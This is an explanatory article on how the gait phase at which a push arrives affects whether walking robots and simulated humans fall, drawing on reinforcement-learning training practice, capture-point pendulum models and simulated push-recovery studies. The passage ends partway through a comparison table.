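# Adversarial pushes timed to the gait cycle of legged robots

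## Walking cycles, pushes and randomized training

A legged robot walks by repeating a cycle of steps, and the same push can have a different effect depending on when in the cycle it arrives. Many current walking robots run a locomotion policy, a neural network that turns sensor readings into joint commands. Engineers train the policy in simulation, pushing the robot at random so that it learns to stay upright. Some researchers then train a second network, a learned adversary, which is rewarded for choosing disturbances that make the robot fall.

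Push-recovery experiments have measured how the effect of a push varies over a step. Experiments with learned adversaries have shown that modest pushes can make robots with well-trained policies fall, but the main papers do not report when in the step those pushes occurred. There is therefore more evidence that timing matters than that adversaries exploit it.

### The walking cycle

A gait cycle runs from one touchdown of a foot, the moment it lands, to the next touchdown of the same foot. The foot is in stance while it is on the ground and in swing while it is in the air. Gait phase is the position within the cycle, which researchers give as a percentage or as an angle from 0 to 360 degrees, usually measured from a touchdown.

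When a person walks at an ordinary pace, one gait cycle runs from 0 percent, when the right foot lands, to 100 percent, when it lands again. The right foot stays on the ground until about 60 percent and then swings until 100. The left foot follows the same schedule half a cycle later, so it lands at 50 percent. Both feet are on the ground from about 0 to 10 percent and from 50 to 60 percent, which is called double support. One foot carries the whole body for the other 80 percent or so. A humanoid robot's percentages depend on its speed and its policy, but in a walk the events come in the same order.

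Four legs allow more patterns. In the trot, a common gait for quadruped robots, the left front and right hind feet swing together while the other two stand, and then the pairs swap. Each cycle has two touchdowns, and two feet land at each. If every foot spends half the cycle on the ground, one pair lands just as the other lifts. A longer stance gives a brief overlap with all four feet down, and a shorter one gives moments with no feet down. For most of a trot, the robot therefore stands on two diagonally opposite feet, and its support is a narrow strip between them.

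Engineers cannot always read the gait phase from the controller. Many humanoid controllers use a fixed periodic clock that assigns each foot to swing or stance, as Wang, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *TactileStep*. They needed finer phases to teach a Unitree G1 humanoid to land its feet softly, so they infer four phases from contact. A foot counts as touching when the force under it or the area of contact passes a threshold. A foot in the air is in "swing" until it is both low and moving downward, when it becomes "pre-landing". It is "landing" for a fixed number of control steps after first contact, and then in "stance". Other policies have no clock. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) kept gait-dependent elements out of both the reward and the commands, so the stepping pattern emerges from training.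 Anyone reporting the phase at which a push hit such a robot has to reconstruct it from the foot contacts.

### Force, duration and impulse

The impulse of a push, in newton-seconds (N·s), is its force in newtons multiplied by its duration in seconds. Dividing the impulse by the robot's mass gives the change in speed. For example, a 100 N push that lasts 0.2 s has an impulse of 20 N·s, which changes the speed of a 50 kg robot's body by 20 / 50 = 0.4 m/s.

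For scale, 100 N is about the weight of a 10 kg load, and 0.4 m/s is a slow walk. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) commanded that forward speed when they ran their simplest attacks on a simulated ANYmal, a quadruped made by ANYbotics. A sideways push of 20 N·s on a 50 kg robot walking at that speed would make its body drift sideways as fast as it moved forward.

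An impulse of 20 N·s can come from 400 N over 0.05 s or from 20 N over a full second, and either would change the speed of a block sliding on ice by the same amount. A walking robot can push back against the ground with its feet. It has little time to do so during a short blow, so the impulse still predicts its change in speed fairly well. Over a second, the robot takes a step or more and can cancel much of the push before it ends. Force alone is therefore a poor measure of a push, and a limit on force does not limit impulse, since 100 N held for one second gives 100 N·s. This matters when comparing papers, because some state their pushes as forces and others as changes in speed.

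### How a policy learns to walk

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and reward. At each control step the policy receives an observation and outputs an action, the simulator advances the physics, and a formula scores the result. The training algorithm adjusts the policy network to raise the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Wang and colleagues multiply the weight of a reward by 0.99 for every step it lies in the future. At 50 control steps per second, a common rate, a reward two seconds away counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one.

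Much of the open practice in this field goes back to legged_gym, the training code released by Rudin and colleagues. They simulated thousands of ANYmal robots in parallel on one graphics processor and trained a policy for flat ground in under four minutes and one for uneven terrain in twenty. NVIDIA's *Isaac Lab* (2025), the successor to the simulator they used, applies the same method to eleven robots, including the quadruped Spot and the humanoids G1, H1 and Digit.

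Rudin and colleagues give the policy the body's linear and angular velocity, the direction of gravity, each joint's position and speed, the previous action, the commanded velocity, and 108 measurements of terrain height around the robot. The reward is a weighted sum of nine terms. The main ones reward following the commanded velocity, and others penalize joint torque, jerky motion and collisions. One term rewards longer steps, mostly because they look better.

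The actions are joint targets, meaning desired angles for the joints. The policy does not set motor torques directly. A simple feedback rule, the PD controller, turns each target into a torque:

τ = Kp (a − q) − Kd v

Here a is the target angle, q the measured angle and v the speed of the joint, while Kp and Kd are fixed gains. The joint behaves like a damped spring that pulls toward the target. The G1 policy of Wang and colleagues outputs 29 such targets at every step. When a push displaces a leg, the joints resist immediately, and the policy responds at the next control step by changing the targets.

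Both groups use proximal policy optimization, which trains the policy in rounds. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the reward still to come. In each round, the robots walk for a short stretch, and the algorithm shifts the policy by a limited amount toward actions that turned out better than the critic predicted. Rudin and colleagues found that the policy learned poorly when each robot contributed fewer than 25 consecutive time steps, or half a second of simulated time, to a round.

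### What counts as a fall

In simulation, Rudin and colleagues treat a robot as having failed when its base (its main body) touches anything. The episode then ends and the robot starts again. Contact between a knee or shank and the ground reduces the reward but does not end the episode. Episodes also end after 20 seconds, in which case the training code adds the critic's estimate of future reward so that the time limit is not treated as a failure.

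Other code also uses tilt. Japanese notes on the open training code for Unitree's robots, *環境設定パラメータ(velocity_env_cfg.py)*, list two failure conditions, a contact force above 1 N on the base or a lean of more than 0.8 radians (about 46 degrees). A robot that leans 50 degrees but might have recovered fails under the tilt rule, but not under the contact rule alone. Fall counts from different papers are therefore comparable only to the extent that their rules agree.

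Shi and colleagues try to cause the events that normally end a training episode, such as the robot falling over or its base hitting something. Accordingly, "fall" below means that the robot topples or its main body hits the ground, and excludes any stumble from which it recovers, however severe.

Ending the episode when the robot falls teaches the policy to avoid falling, because the robot receives no further reward. Some designers also reward survival directly. Wang and colleagues give a constant reward for every step on which the robot has not yet failed, and they weight it more heavily than the reward for following the commanded velocity.

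### Random physics and random pushes

No simulator matches a real robot exactly, because floors differ in friction, motors respond late, and sensors are noisy. The usual remedy is domain randomization, which varies physics, noise and pushes at random during training. A policy trained to work across the whole range has a better chance of working on the real robot. Wang and colleagues draw the friction coefficient between 0.3 and 1.6, add or remove up to 2 kg at the torso, shift its center of mass by a few centimeters, and delay the motor commands by up to two control steps. They also corrupt the policy's sensor readings but give the critic clean ones.

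Randomized training also includes pushes, usually as a velocity kick. The software draws a random velocity from a given range and assigns it to the robot's main body, rather than simulating a hand or a pole pressing on the robot. According to the documentation for *isaaclab.envs.mdp*, Isaac Lab's library of ready-made training functions, this has an effect similar to a random impulse. The whole impulse arrives between one control step and the next. The same library can also apply random forces and torques to chosen parts of the robot. If a force lasts 0.2 s, a policy running at 50 steps per second can respond about ten times before it ends.

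Neither version gives the policy a signal that a push has happened. In each step, *Isaac Lab* applies recurring events such as pushes after it computes the rewards and just before it computes the next observation, so the first sign of a push is a set of readings that no longer fits the last command. The G1 policy has less information about a push than the ANYmal policy, because its observations include the body's angular velocity but not its linear velocity. It has to infer a sideways push from the joints, the tilt, the pressure under its feet and its camera.

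The settings in actual use are fairly close to one another:

| Source | Robot | When | Size of the push | Largest change in speed along one axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rudin and colleagues | ANYmal quadruped | every 10 s | velocity kick, forward/back and sideways | 1 m/s |
| *環境設定パラメータ(velocity_env_cfg.py)* | Unitree robots | every 5 to 10 s | velocity kick, forward/back and sideways | 0.5 m/s |
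| Wang and colleagues | Unitree G1 humanoid | every 7 to 10 s | velocity kick as above, plus a random spin of up to 0.52 rad/s in roll and pitch and 0.78 rad/s in yaw | 0.5 m/s |
| Shi and colleagues, randomized policy | ANYmal quadruped | continuously, changing 5 times a second | force up to 100 N | 0.4 m/s per 0.2 s, if the robot weighs 50 kg |

These pushes are large. The G1 in *TactileStep* trains at forward speeds between 0.45 and 0.55 m/s, so the strongest sideways kick about equals its walking speed, and a kick near the limit on both axes is about 0.7 m/s. On a 50 kg robot, the 1 m/s kick of Rudin and colleagues would be an impulse of 50 N·s, two and a half times that of the example of 100 N for 0.2 s.

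Wang and colleagues ran 2,048 simulated robots for 50,000 rounds of 24 steps each, which comes to about a year and a half of simulated walking. At one push every 7 to 10 seconds, the policy received on the order of five million pushes. Their timing does not depend on the robot's state. When the timer runs out, the software draws a direction and a size and applies the push at whatever point in the step the robot has reached. Any combination of size, direction and phase within the range can occur, but the worst ones may not come up often enough to teach the policy much.

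Training with random forces does help. Shi and colleagues trained one ANYmal policy with the random forces in the last row of the table and another without them, and the first survived larger pushes. They then trained an adversary against the first policy, limited to the same 100 N, and the robot still fell. The adversary could differ from the random forces only in how it chose the direction, size and timing of its pushes. Why does a policy trained on so many random pushes still fall to pushes of ordinary size, and how much of this is due to their timing?

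## Why the same push does more harm at some moments of a step

While one foot is in the air, the body is falling away from the foot it stands on. An error from a push early in the step has longer to grow before the next foot lands. If the push comes late, the robot has less time to move that foot and so can do less to correct the error. A simple model of walking combines the two effects to give a fall threshold for each moment of the step, which is the smallest push in a given direction that makes the robot fall.

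### A walker as a falling pendulum

Robot engineers often reduce a walker to the linear inverted pendulum. The whole mass m sits at one point, the center of mass, on a weightless leg that changes length so that the mass stays at a constant height h. The leg can only push along its own line, from the foot at position p to the mass at position x. To hold the height constant, the vertical part of that push has to equal the weight, mg. The horizontal part is then mg(x − p)/h, and dividing by the mass gives

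acceleration = ω²(x − p), where ω = √(g/h)

A mass ahead of its foot accelerates forward, and the farther ahead it is, the faster it accelerates. The constant ω, which is 3.74 per second at a height of 0.7 m, determines how quickly the mass falls.

Chappell, Wang and Kormushev (2020), in *Asynchronous Real-Time Optimization of Footstep Placement and Timing in Bipedal Walking Robots*, write the solution as one part that grows as e^(ωt) and another that dies away as e^(−ωt). The growing part is proportional to x + v/ω − p, where v is the velocity of the mass. The spot ξ = x + v/ω is the capture point. If the foot stands exactly there, the growing part is zero, and the mass glides to a stop above the foot. If the foot stands anywhere else, the capture point moves away from it:

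rate of change of ξ = ω(ξ − p)

In each step of ordinary walking, the capture point moves ahead of the standing foot, and the next foot lands a fixed distance from it. In *Walking Control Based on Step Timing Adaptation* (2017), Khadiv, Herzog and colleagues control only this point and not the horizontal motion of the mass, because the mass always drifts toward its capture point.

Suppose a short push of impulse J arrives at time t after the start of a step. It changes the velocity by J/m but not the position, so the capture point jumps by J/(mω). The planned and displaced capture points both follow the rule above with the same foot position p, so the gap between them grows at a rate of ω times its size. By touchdown, at time T, the gap has grown by a factor of e^(ω(T−t)). If the foot lands farther over by exactly the size of the gap, it is in the planned position relative to the capture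 point, and the walk continues, displaced to one side or ahead. If the foot cannot reach that far, the remaining error keeps growing.

### A threshold for each moment

The distance by which the robot can move its landing spot has two limits. One is the reach r, the greatest extra distance that the leg's geometry allows. The other is time. If the foot can add a speed u to its planned motion, and the controller takes a delay d to respond, then the available shift is

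A(t) = min(r, u(T − t − d))

In this reckoning the robot falls when the shift it needs exceeds the shift it has. Setting the two equal and solving for the impulse gives the threshold:

J*(t) = mω · A(t) · e^(−ω(T−t))

Zhang and Fu (2016), in *Capturability-based Analysis of Legged Robot with Consideration of Swing Legs*, found the same tradeoff for a robot that stands still until a push makes it step. The largest capture-point jump it can recover from in one step is the distance its foot can cover in a time τ, divided by e^τ, with time in units of 1/ω. They describe this as a competition between the swinging leg and the standing leg. In their leg simulations, the distance covered grew roughly as τ^1.66. A leg starting from rest therefore covers very little ground in a short time, so late corrections are less effective than the constant speed u assumed here implies.

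This example uses m = 35 kg, h = 0.7 m, T = 0.4 s, r = 0.25 m, u = 1 m/s and d = 0.05 s, which are illustrative values and describe no particular robot. The delay d is plausible for a learned policy because, at 50 control steps per second, two steps of motor lag alone take 0.04 s. The table shows a push of 5 N·s at different moments of the step. The push moves the capture point by 3.8 cm whenever it arrives, and the last column gives the threshold for each moment.

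| Push at | Growth factor until touchdown | Landing shift needed for 5 N·s | Landing shift available | Threshold J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 4.5 | 17 cm | 25 cm | 7.3 N·s |
| 0.1 s | 3.1 | 12 cm | 25 cm | 10.7 N·s |
| 0.2 s | 2.1 | 8 cm | 15 cm | 9.3 N·s |
| 0.3 s | 1.5 | 5.5 cm | 5 cm | 4.5 N·s |

At the start of the step, the 5 N·s push requires the foot to shift three times as far as it would at 0.3 s. The robot still survives the early push and falls after the late one, because the foot can shift 25 cm at the start of the step and only 5 cm near the end. The push needed to cause a fall is largest at 0.1 s, the last moment when the foot still has time to use its full reach. It is 2.4 times as strong as the push needed at 0.3 s. Two steps make a gait cycle of 0.8 s, so 0.1 s and 0.3 s are at 12.5 and 37.5 percent of the cycle.

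Faraji, Müllhaupt and Ijspeert (2018), in *Imprecise dynamic walking with time-projection control*, found half of this pattern using a more detailed model, with separate pendulums for the torso and the legs. They applied pushes of equal size during different parts of a step and measured how far the gait had strayed from normal at the following touchdowns. A push of the same size and duration could do more harm when it came earlier, as the growth factor predicts. However, their controller's equations contain no hard limits on torque or step length, so the model foot does not run out of time or reach as a real one would. They also did not measure whether these deviations led to falls.

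### Why the low point can move

The curve above has its weak stretch late in the step, but that depends on the robot. Changing one assumption at a time gives these thresholds, in N·s:

| Change to the model | 0 s | 0.1 s | 0.2 s | 0.3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 10.7 | 9.3 | 4.5 |
| Delay of 0.01 s instead of 0.05 s | 7.3 | 10.7 | 11.8 | 8.1 |
| Foot speed of 2 m/s instead of 1 m/s | 7.3 | 10.7 | 15.5 | 9.0 |
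| Reach of 0.1 m instead of 0.25 m | 2.9 | 4.3 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Ankle moves the support point by 5 cm | 12.4 | 15.1 | 12.7 | 6.6 |
| Second recovery step, same reach | 9.0 | 13.0 | 12.8 | 9.5 |

A quicker response or a faster foot helps only against late pushes. With a foot speed of 2 m/s, the start of the step becomes the most vulnerable of the four moments. In simulation, Chappell and colleagues ran a fast planning method alongside a slow one, producing new footsteps about 250 times a second. The combined planner recovered from larger pushes in every direction than the slow method alone, which ran at 25 per second. This is some evidence that speed of response matters, though part of the gain may come from having a spare planner when one fails.

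The reach depends on direction, and for sideways pushes it also depends on which foot is in the air. A robot standing on its left foot has plenty of room to swing its right foot outward to the right. If the push goes left, the right foot has to move toward the left leg, which soon blocks it. In the simulated humanoid of Khadiv and colleagues, the swinging foot's landing spot could vary by 20 cm to one side but only 10 cm to the other, and the limits swapped with each step. The robot therefore has a short reach for a leftward push in one half of the gait cycle and a long reach in the other. In the pendulum model, reducing the reach from 25 cm to 10 cm lowers the threshold at the start of a step from 7.3 to 2.9 N·s.

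The plain model also gives the robot no way to resist a push before the foot lands. A real humanoid can use its ankles to press down with its toes or heel, which moves the point where the ground's force acts (p in the equations) within the outline of its sole. If the ankle shifts that point 5 cm toward the capture point and holds it there, the threshold rises by mω × 5 cm × (1 − e^(−ω(T−t))). This is 5.1 N·s for a push at the start of the step but only 2.0 N·s for one at 0.3 s, because the ankle torque then has less time to act. Some gaits prevent this for part of the step. In *Robust Push Recovery on Bipedal Robots*, Dai and Ames (2025) simulated Cassie, a two-legged robot with no upper body, walking from heel to toe. During recovery, its forward speed changed much faster while it stood on its toe alone than while its foot was flat.

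A robot can also resist a push by swinging its arms and trunk in the direction of the fall, as a person does on the edge of a curb. The swing pushes the rest of the body back for as long as it can keep accelerating. Neither Khadiv and colleagues nor Dai and Ames include this motion, though Dai and Ames expect it would help a full humanoid.

The basic threshold requires a complete recovery at the next touchdown, and the row with a second recovery step shows how much it depends on that requirement. *Capturability* is the field's term for whether a robot can come to a stop within a given number of steps. *Capturability-Aware Footstep Planning in Cluttered Environments* (2026) defines an N-step capture point as a spot where a footfall leaves the robot able to stop within N − 1 further steps. Zhang and Fu calculated that a second step raises the largest recoverable jump by 10 to 34 percent, with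 an average of 19. A third step adds 5 percent on average and a fourth 1.6. Their robot always steps as soon as the push arrives. The second step helps more when the push comes late in a step, because the first footfall then comes too soon to correct much. For a push at 0.3 s, the second step more than doubles the threshold. With two steps allowed, the threshold is lowest for a push at 0.35 s, at 6.1 N·s, because the foot can no longer change course and the error grows through the rest of this step and all of the next.

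For a 35 kg robot, the 0.5 m/s velocity kicks in Unitree's training settings amount to 17.5 N·s, more than any threshold in the table. A robot that keeps walking through such kicks must be combining several of the resources that the table adds one by one. The pendulum model is therefore a poor guide to how hard a push a given policy can take. It is more useful for predicting that the threshold changes within a step, by a factor of about two under most of these assumptions. Push-recovery studies that measure the threshold at different phases of the step can test this prediction.

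### Landing sooner or later

So far the foot has always landed at the planned time. Changing the touchdown time is a strong remedy, because the error grows exponentially until the foot lands. In the pendulum model, the best time to land is as soon as the foot can reach its farthest point, which is 0.3 s after the push for the illustrative values. A robot pushed at the start of its step should therefore land 0.1 s early, and one pushed at 0.3 s should land 0.2 s late. Either way the threshold is 10.7 N·s, so the curve becomes flat. This holds for a robot that steps in place and is pushed from the front or back. In forward walking, landing late has a drawback, because the planned forward fall also has more time to develop.

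Khadiv and colleagues built a controller that chooses where and when to take the next step, 1,000 times a second. They showed that, for the pendulum, choosing well for the next step alone keeps the robot upright whenever that is still possible. The robot can recover if the distance between capture point and foot at the start of a step is at most L/(e^(ωT) − 1), where L is the longest step and T is the shortest step time. With their values of 0.5 m for L and 0.8 m for the height of the mass, that limit is about 49 cm if steps can be as short as 0.2 s, and about 11 cm if every step has to take 0.5 s.

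They then simulated a 60 kg Sarcos humanoid with passive ankles and pushed it sideways at the pelvis. With fixed step times, it survived at most 200 N for 0.1 s, or 20 N·s. With adjustable timing, it survived 390 N for 0.3 s, or 117 N·s, by taking five steps of the minimum duration. The ratio of nearly six overstates the effect somewhat, because the robot was walking forward in the fixed-time trial but stepping in place in the other, where the push also lasted three times as long. Their pendulum simulations give a cleaner comparison. Their controller beat an older one with fixed steps of 0.5 s, but the older one did exactly as well when it always stepped at the minimum time. The advantage therefore came from quick steps, and a robot could get it by always stepping quickly, though this would use more energy, work the motors harder and require more frequent changes of foot.

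Robots also delay steps in simulation. Chappell and colleagues pushed a simulated stepping robot sideways with 40 N for 0.1 s. With one of their planners, the robot cut its current step short to get its weight onto the foot that could resist the push. With the other, it was already on the resisting foot and stayed there longer. The robot did not have to move its footsteps sideways with either planner, as it did with a planner that used fixed timing.

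It is less clear how much adjusting step timing helps a robot that can also recover in other ways. Dai and Ames pushed Cassie forward with 130 N for 0.5 s while it stepped in place, and disabled one ability at a time. The controller kept Cassie up when it could adjust foot placement, step timing and, through the ankle, the center of pressure under the foot. It failed when any one of the three was disabled. Without step timing or ankle control, the robot partly recovered but then needed a second step longer than its leg could make. The researchers set a minimum swing time of 0.2 s because a leg with limited torque cannot complete a shorter swing.

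A learned policy tied to a fixed gait clock cannot easily land a foot early or late in response to a push. A policy without a clock, like that of Rudin and colleagues, does not have this constraint, but it may not learn to vary its timing well.

### Trips

The pendulum model includes the spot where the next foot will land but no swinging leg, so it can't represent a push on the leg in the air, though it can represent the consequences. Suppose the foot and lower leg behave like a 2 kg mass. An impulse of 2 N·s stops a foot that is swinging at 1 m/s, while the same impulse on the whole 35 kg body changes its speed by only 0.06 m/s. If the foot then lands 10 cm short, the capture point is 10 cm farther ahead of it than planned, as if the body had received a forward push of 13 N·s at touchdown. The example robot can recover in one step from at most 7.3 N·s at that moment.

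A light knock does not move a foot that is bearing the robot's weight. During swing, the outcome depends on whether the leg can clear the obstacle and catch up. Early in the swing, it has time to do both. Very late in the swing, the foot can fall short only by the small distance that remains. The worst moment is in between, when the time left before touchdown is roughly what the leg needs to get free.

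A controller can soften a trip by changing where the foot is due to land. The control law of Faraji and colleagues computes each landing position from the errors of both the pelvis and the swinging foot. When the foot is behind schedule, the law shortens the step, because speeding up a heavy leg takes a lot of effort, and corrects the remaining error in later steps. They compared it in simulation on the Atlas humanoid with a rule based on the capture point alone. The two behaved much alike at slow stepping rates, but at three steps a second, where the leg's inertia matters more, the capture-point rule produced large variations from step to step.

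Velocity kicks to the main body do not teach a policy to handle a blow to the foot. Any ability to recover from trips comes from training on uneven terrain or from forces that the designers apply separately to the legs.

### Slips

A foot slips when the sideways force on it exceeds the friction coefficient μ times the vertical force. In the pendulum model, the ratio of horizontal to vertical force is |x − p|/h, the horizontal distance between the mass and the foot divided by the height of the mass. On a floor with μ = 0.3, the slipperiest that Wang and colleagues used in training, a robot with its mass at a height of 0.7 m can place its foot at most 21 cm to the side of its mass before the foot slides. A long recovery step can therefore cause a slip, and on a slippery floor the robot may not be able to use the full reach r that the threshold formula assumes.

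A foot slips more easily just after touchdown because it carries little weight at first. If it bears a fifth of the weight of a 35 kg robot and the friction coefficient is 0.5, it can resist about 34 N of sideways force, compared with 172 N once it bears the full weight. A sideways push on the landing leg that would not move the foot in mid-stance can therefore make it skid just after contact. The foot can also still be moving over the ground when it lands. Faraji and colleagues reserve the last 20 percent of each step for bringing the foot to a standstill relative to the floor, and they warn that reserving less risks a horizontal impact or a slip. A late push on the body uses up this time because the robot has to correct for the push just when the foot should be settling.

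Much of the planning work leaves out the impact of the feet at touchdown. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Quadruped Capturability and Push Recovery via a Switched-Systems Characterization of Dynamic Balance*, neglect it and say that including it would greatly complicate the problem. Dai and Ames model the legs as massless, so no impact occurs.

The pendulum equations fail while a standing foot is slipping, but they still indicate the direction in which the robot will lose balance. The slip changes the distance between the capture point and the foot without any push on the body. Khadiv and colleagues tested this by striking the humanoid's standing left foot toward the left. The capture point then diverged to the right faster than planned, and the robot had to step farther right with its other foot. It recovered from 80 N·s on the foot with fixed step times and from 279 N·s with adjustable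 ones. As with the pelvis pushes, the robot was walking forward in one trial and stepping in place in the other. It was able to recover because its controller measured where the ground's force was acting at every control cycle and did not try to steer that point.

### Tipping over the diagonal of a trot

Chen and colleagues treat each foot of a trotting quadruped as a point, so the combined ground force can only act somewhere on the line segment between the two diagonal feet on the ground. The robot can shift where the force acts along that line by putting more weight on one foot than the other, but it cannot move it off the line.

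When a legged robot stands on two diagonally opposite feet, those feet immediately resist a push along the line between them, but a push across the line tips the body over it like an inverted pendulum until the other pair lands. If the feet form a rectangle 0.6 m long and 0.4 m wide, the line from the right hind foot to the left front foot points about 34 degrees to the left of straight ahead. While that pair is on the ground, a push in that direction has no component across the line. After the pairs swap, the same push meets the other diagonal at 67 degrees, and 92 percent of it acts across that line. For a purely sideways push, 83 percent acts across the line whichever pair is standing, so the swap makes little difference and the time left until touchdown matters more.

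Quadrupeds also tend to carry their bodies lower than humanoids, which makes them fall faster. With the mass at 0.5 m, ω is 4.4 per second, and an error grows by a factor of 3.8 in 0.3 s, compared with 3.1 at a height of 0.7 m. But the robot can stop if the line between its next two feet passes through the capture point, so neither foot has to land exactly on it.

The supporting line changes with every step, so Chen and colleagues define balance separately for each moment in the gait. A position and velocity that are safe while one pair of feet is down may be unsafe while the other pair is. Their planner looks up which states are recoverable at each point of a fixed gait schedule. On a replica of the Mini Cheetah, a small research quadruped, they report withstanding pushes up to twice as strong as a leading controller did. Adding a short overlap in which all four feet are down widens the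 support from a line to an area, so the robot can resist a push from any direction during the overlap.

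## Measured fall thresholds through the step

To measure how the fall threshold changes within a step, an experimenter has to push the same walker at several chosen moments and record which pushes make it fall. Few researchers have done this, almost all in simulation. In the two experiments with the clearest results on falling, late pushes were more dangerous than early ones. A third group found early pushes worse, but it measured how far the walker strayed from its normal gait, not whether it fell.

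### Four moments of one swing

Kumar, Ha and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Control Policy for Fall Prevention on an Assistive Walking Device*, simulated a man of average build wearing a powered walking aid at his hips. They trained one neural network to control his body and copy recorded human walking while forces of up to 800 N struck his pelvis for 0.05 s at random points in the gait cycle. The strongest pushes changed his speed by about 0.5 m/s, as much as the largest pushes in Unitree's training settings. A second network controls the aid and applies up to 30 N·m of torque at his hips when a classifier predicts from the aid's sensors that he is about to fall.

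Kumar and colleagues then pushed the man for 0.04 s at 10, 30, 60 or 90 percent of the way through the left leg's swing. For each moment, they mapped the sizes and directions of push after which he returned to a steady walk without falling. This set of pushes is the stability region, and its edge is the fall threshold in each direction.

The region was largest for pushes at 30 percent of swing and smallest at 90 percent, a difference of about 28 percent. After the late pushes, his body speed also did not return to normal over the following gait cycles. The researchers suggest that a push just before the heel lands leaves too little time to move the foot. The order matches the pendulum example, in which the threshold was highest early in the step and lowest near the end.

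The effect is smaller than in the pendulum example, where the threshold more than halved. If the 28 percent refers to the area of the region and the region keeps its shape, the threshold in any one direction falls by 12 to 15 percent. The threshold may have changed more in some directions than in others, because the region was far from round. The region barely extended to the right, since the left leg was in the air and could not easily step across the right one.

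However, the 28 percent difference between pushing at the best and worst of the four moments is nearly as large as the aid's effect on the man's stability. In a separate comparison at a fixed moment of the step, the aid enlarged the region by 35 percent.

The tests could also have missed a short vulnerable window. A person's swing lasts about 0.4 s at an ordinary pace, so the four test moments were roughly 0.1 s apart, and a window of 0.05 s could fall between two of them.

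### Forty thousand sideways pushes

Park, Yu and colleagues (2020) varied the moment of the push continuously in *Understanding the Stability of Deep Control Policies for Biped Locomotion*. They simulated a 72 kg human figure that copied recorded walking, and pushed it sideways at the shoulder for 0.2 s. The figure received 10,000 pushes while walking normally and 10,000 at each of three levels of crouch.

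The size and timing of the pushes came from bell curves that matched an earlier experiment with people. The average push had an impulse of 0.535 N·s per kilogram of body mass, which changes the body's speed by about half a meter per second. Timing was measured as a percentage of one step, from one heel's landing to the other's. Both feet are on the ground for the first 20 percent of the step, and one foot swings for the rest.

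Park and colleagues used two measures of stability. One was the success rate, where success means that the figure is still walking 10 seconds after the push. The other was the detour, the farthest the figure strays sideways from its line before it recovers. The two measures gave opposite answers about timing:

- The figure recovered more often from pushes in the first 20 percent of the step than from pushes at 40 to 60 percent.
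- When it did recover, its detour was shorter after later pushes.

Foot placement explains the difference. After an early push, the swinging foot has time to land far from its usual spot, so the figure moves a long way sideways. After a late push, the foot has to come down quickly, close to where it was already going, so the figure moves only a short way sideways if it stays up, but it often falls.

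A selection effect probably also makes late pushes look milder than they were. Detours are meaningful only for trials that end in recovery, and fewer late pushes do. The strongest late pushes probably caused falls and so dropped out of the detour figures. This could affect many trials, because even the best policy recovered within three steps in only 27,993 of its 40,000 trials, or about 70 percent.

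Training with random pushes made the policy much more robust. In a test with a fixed gait and pushes averaging 200 N, a policy trained without pushes survived 3.0 percent of the time in normal walking and 10.1 percent in a moderate crouch. In its few recoveries, the foot landed almost as far forward as in an undisturbed step. The policy trained with pushes had learned to shorten the step as well as move it sideways. It was more robust at every push size and timing, so training raised the threshold throughout the step, but late pushes remained harder to survive than early ones.

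The training pushes may explain part of this. Their timing followed the same bell curve as the test pushes, with a mean of 34 percent of the step and a standard deviation of 21. About one push in nine on that curve arrives after 60 percent of the step, and fewer than one in fifty after 80 percent. The policy therefore had few late pushes in its training, which are the ones it handled worst, and the experiment collected little data on them.

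The two experiments do not quite agree on when in the step a walker best withstands a push. On Park's scale, Kumar and colleagues pushed their walker at about 28, 44, 68 and 92 percent of the step. It was most stable at 44 percent, whereas Park's walker did worse between 40 and 60 percent than early in the step.

The length of the push may account for this, since Kumar's push lasts only a fifth as long as Park's 0.2 s push. Judging by the average speed and stride length in normal walking, a step in Park's experiment lasts a little under 0.6 s, so the push takes up about a third of it. If the stated timing marks the start of the push, a push "at 50 percent" is still acting at 85 percent of the step.

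Park and colleagues always pushed from the side of the standing leg, toward the leg in the air, so the figure could catch itself by swinging that leg outward. Their results do not include the harder case, in which the leg in the air has to cross the standing one.

### People

Park and colleagues took their human data from an earlier study by Lee and colleagues, in which an experimenter pushed 29 healthy adults sideways as they walked in a straight line. The adults varied their speed, stride length and level of crouch. The pushes had to be mild enough to be safe, so the data measure detours, not fall thresholds.

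The timing of the push had a statistically significant effect on the detour. The evidence was strong in the 228 trials in which people recovered in a single step (p < 0.0001) and borderline in the full set of 450, which adds trials with two or three recovery steps (p = 0.048). The size of the push had no detectable effect in the full set. But the experimenter's pushes were fairly similar in size, with a spread of about 18 percent around the mean, while their timing varied widely, so these results don't show that timing matters more than force.

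People also shortened their steps after a sideways push, as the push-trained policy did. For forward and backward pushes, Kumar and colleagues compared their simulated man with a model fitted to human walking, which predicts the next footfall from the body's motion. For four pushes of different sizes, the man's foot landed within 4 cm of the prediction. His recovery steps are therefore realistic in normal cases, but the check did not cover pushes near his fall threshold.

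Trips are different because they act on the leg. In laboratory studies, people whose foot catches an obstacle early in the swing usually lift the same foot over it. Late in the swing, they usually put the foot down at once and clear the obstacle with the other one. This change shows that recovery depends on phase, but it does not give the smallest trip that would cause a fall at each moment.

### Early pushes under a fixed step time

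Faraji, Müllhaupt and Ijspeert (2018) reported the contrary result in *Time-projection control to recover inter-sample disturbances, application to bipedal walking control*. They compared two controllers on a torso-and-legs pendulum model with a mass of 70 kg and a fixed step time. One calculates a new landing position for the foot only at each touchdown, and the other updates it continuously while the foot is in the air.

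In one example, the model walks at 1 m/s and takes two steps a second. A forward push acts from about 0.1 s to 0.4 s after the start of a step. Without correction, the model falls within a few steps. The step-by-step controller first measures the error at touchdown (0.5 s), so the first corrected foot lands at 1.0 s. The continuous controller begins moving the foot at 0.1 s, so the corrected foot lands at 0.5 s.

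They then varied when the push started and ended across the whole step and measured the error, or distance from the normal gait, at each of the next three touchdowns. As the growth factor predicts, early pushes could do more harm than late ones of the same size and length, and a push at the very end of the step had little effect. Longer pushes did more harm, especially if they started early.

With the step-by-step controller, the error at the first touchdown was about as large as with no controller, and the model then overshot on its second step. The continuous controller avoided most of the overshoot. In the footstep trials, either controller brought the model back to its normal gait within about two steps.

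### Why early and late results differ

The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Experiment | Length of push | When the foot can change course | Step time | Measure | Worse when the push comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 0.04 s | during the step | follows a recorded walk | pushes survived | late |
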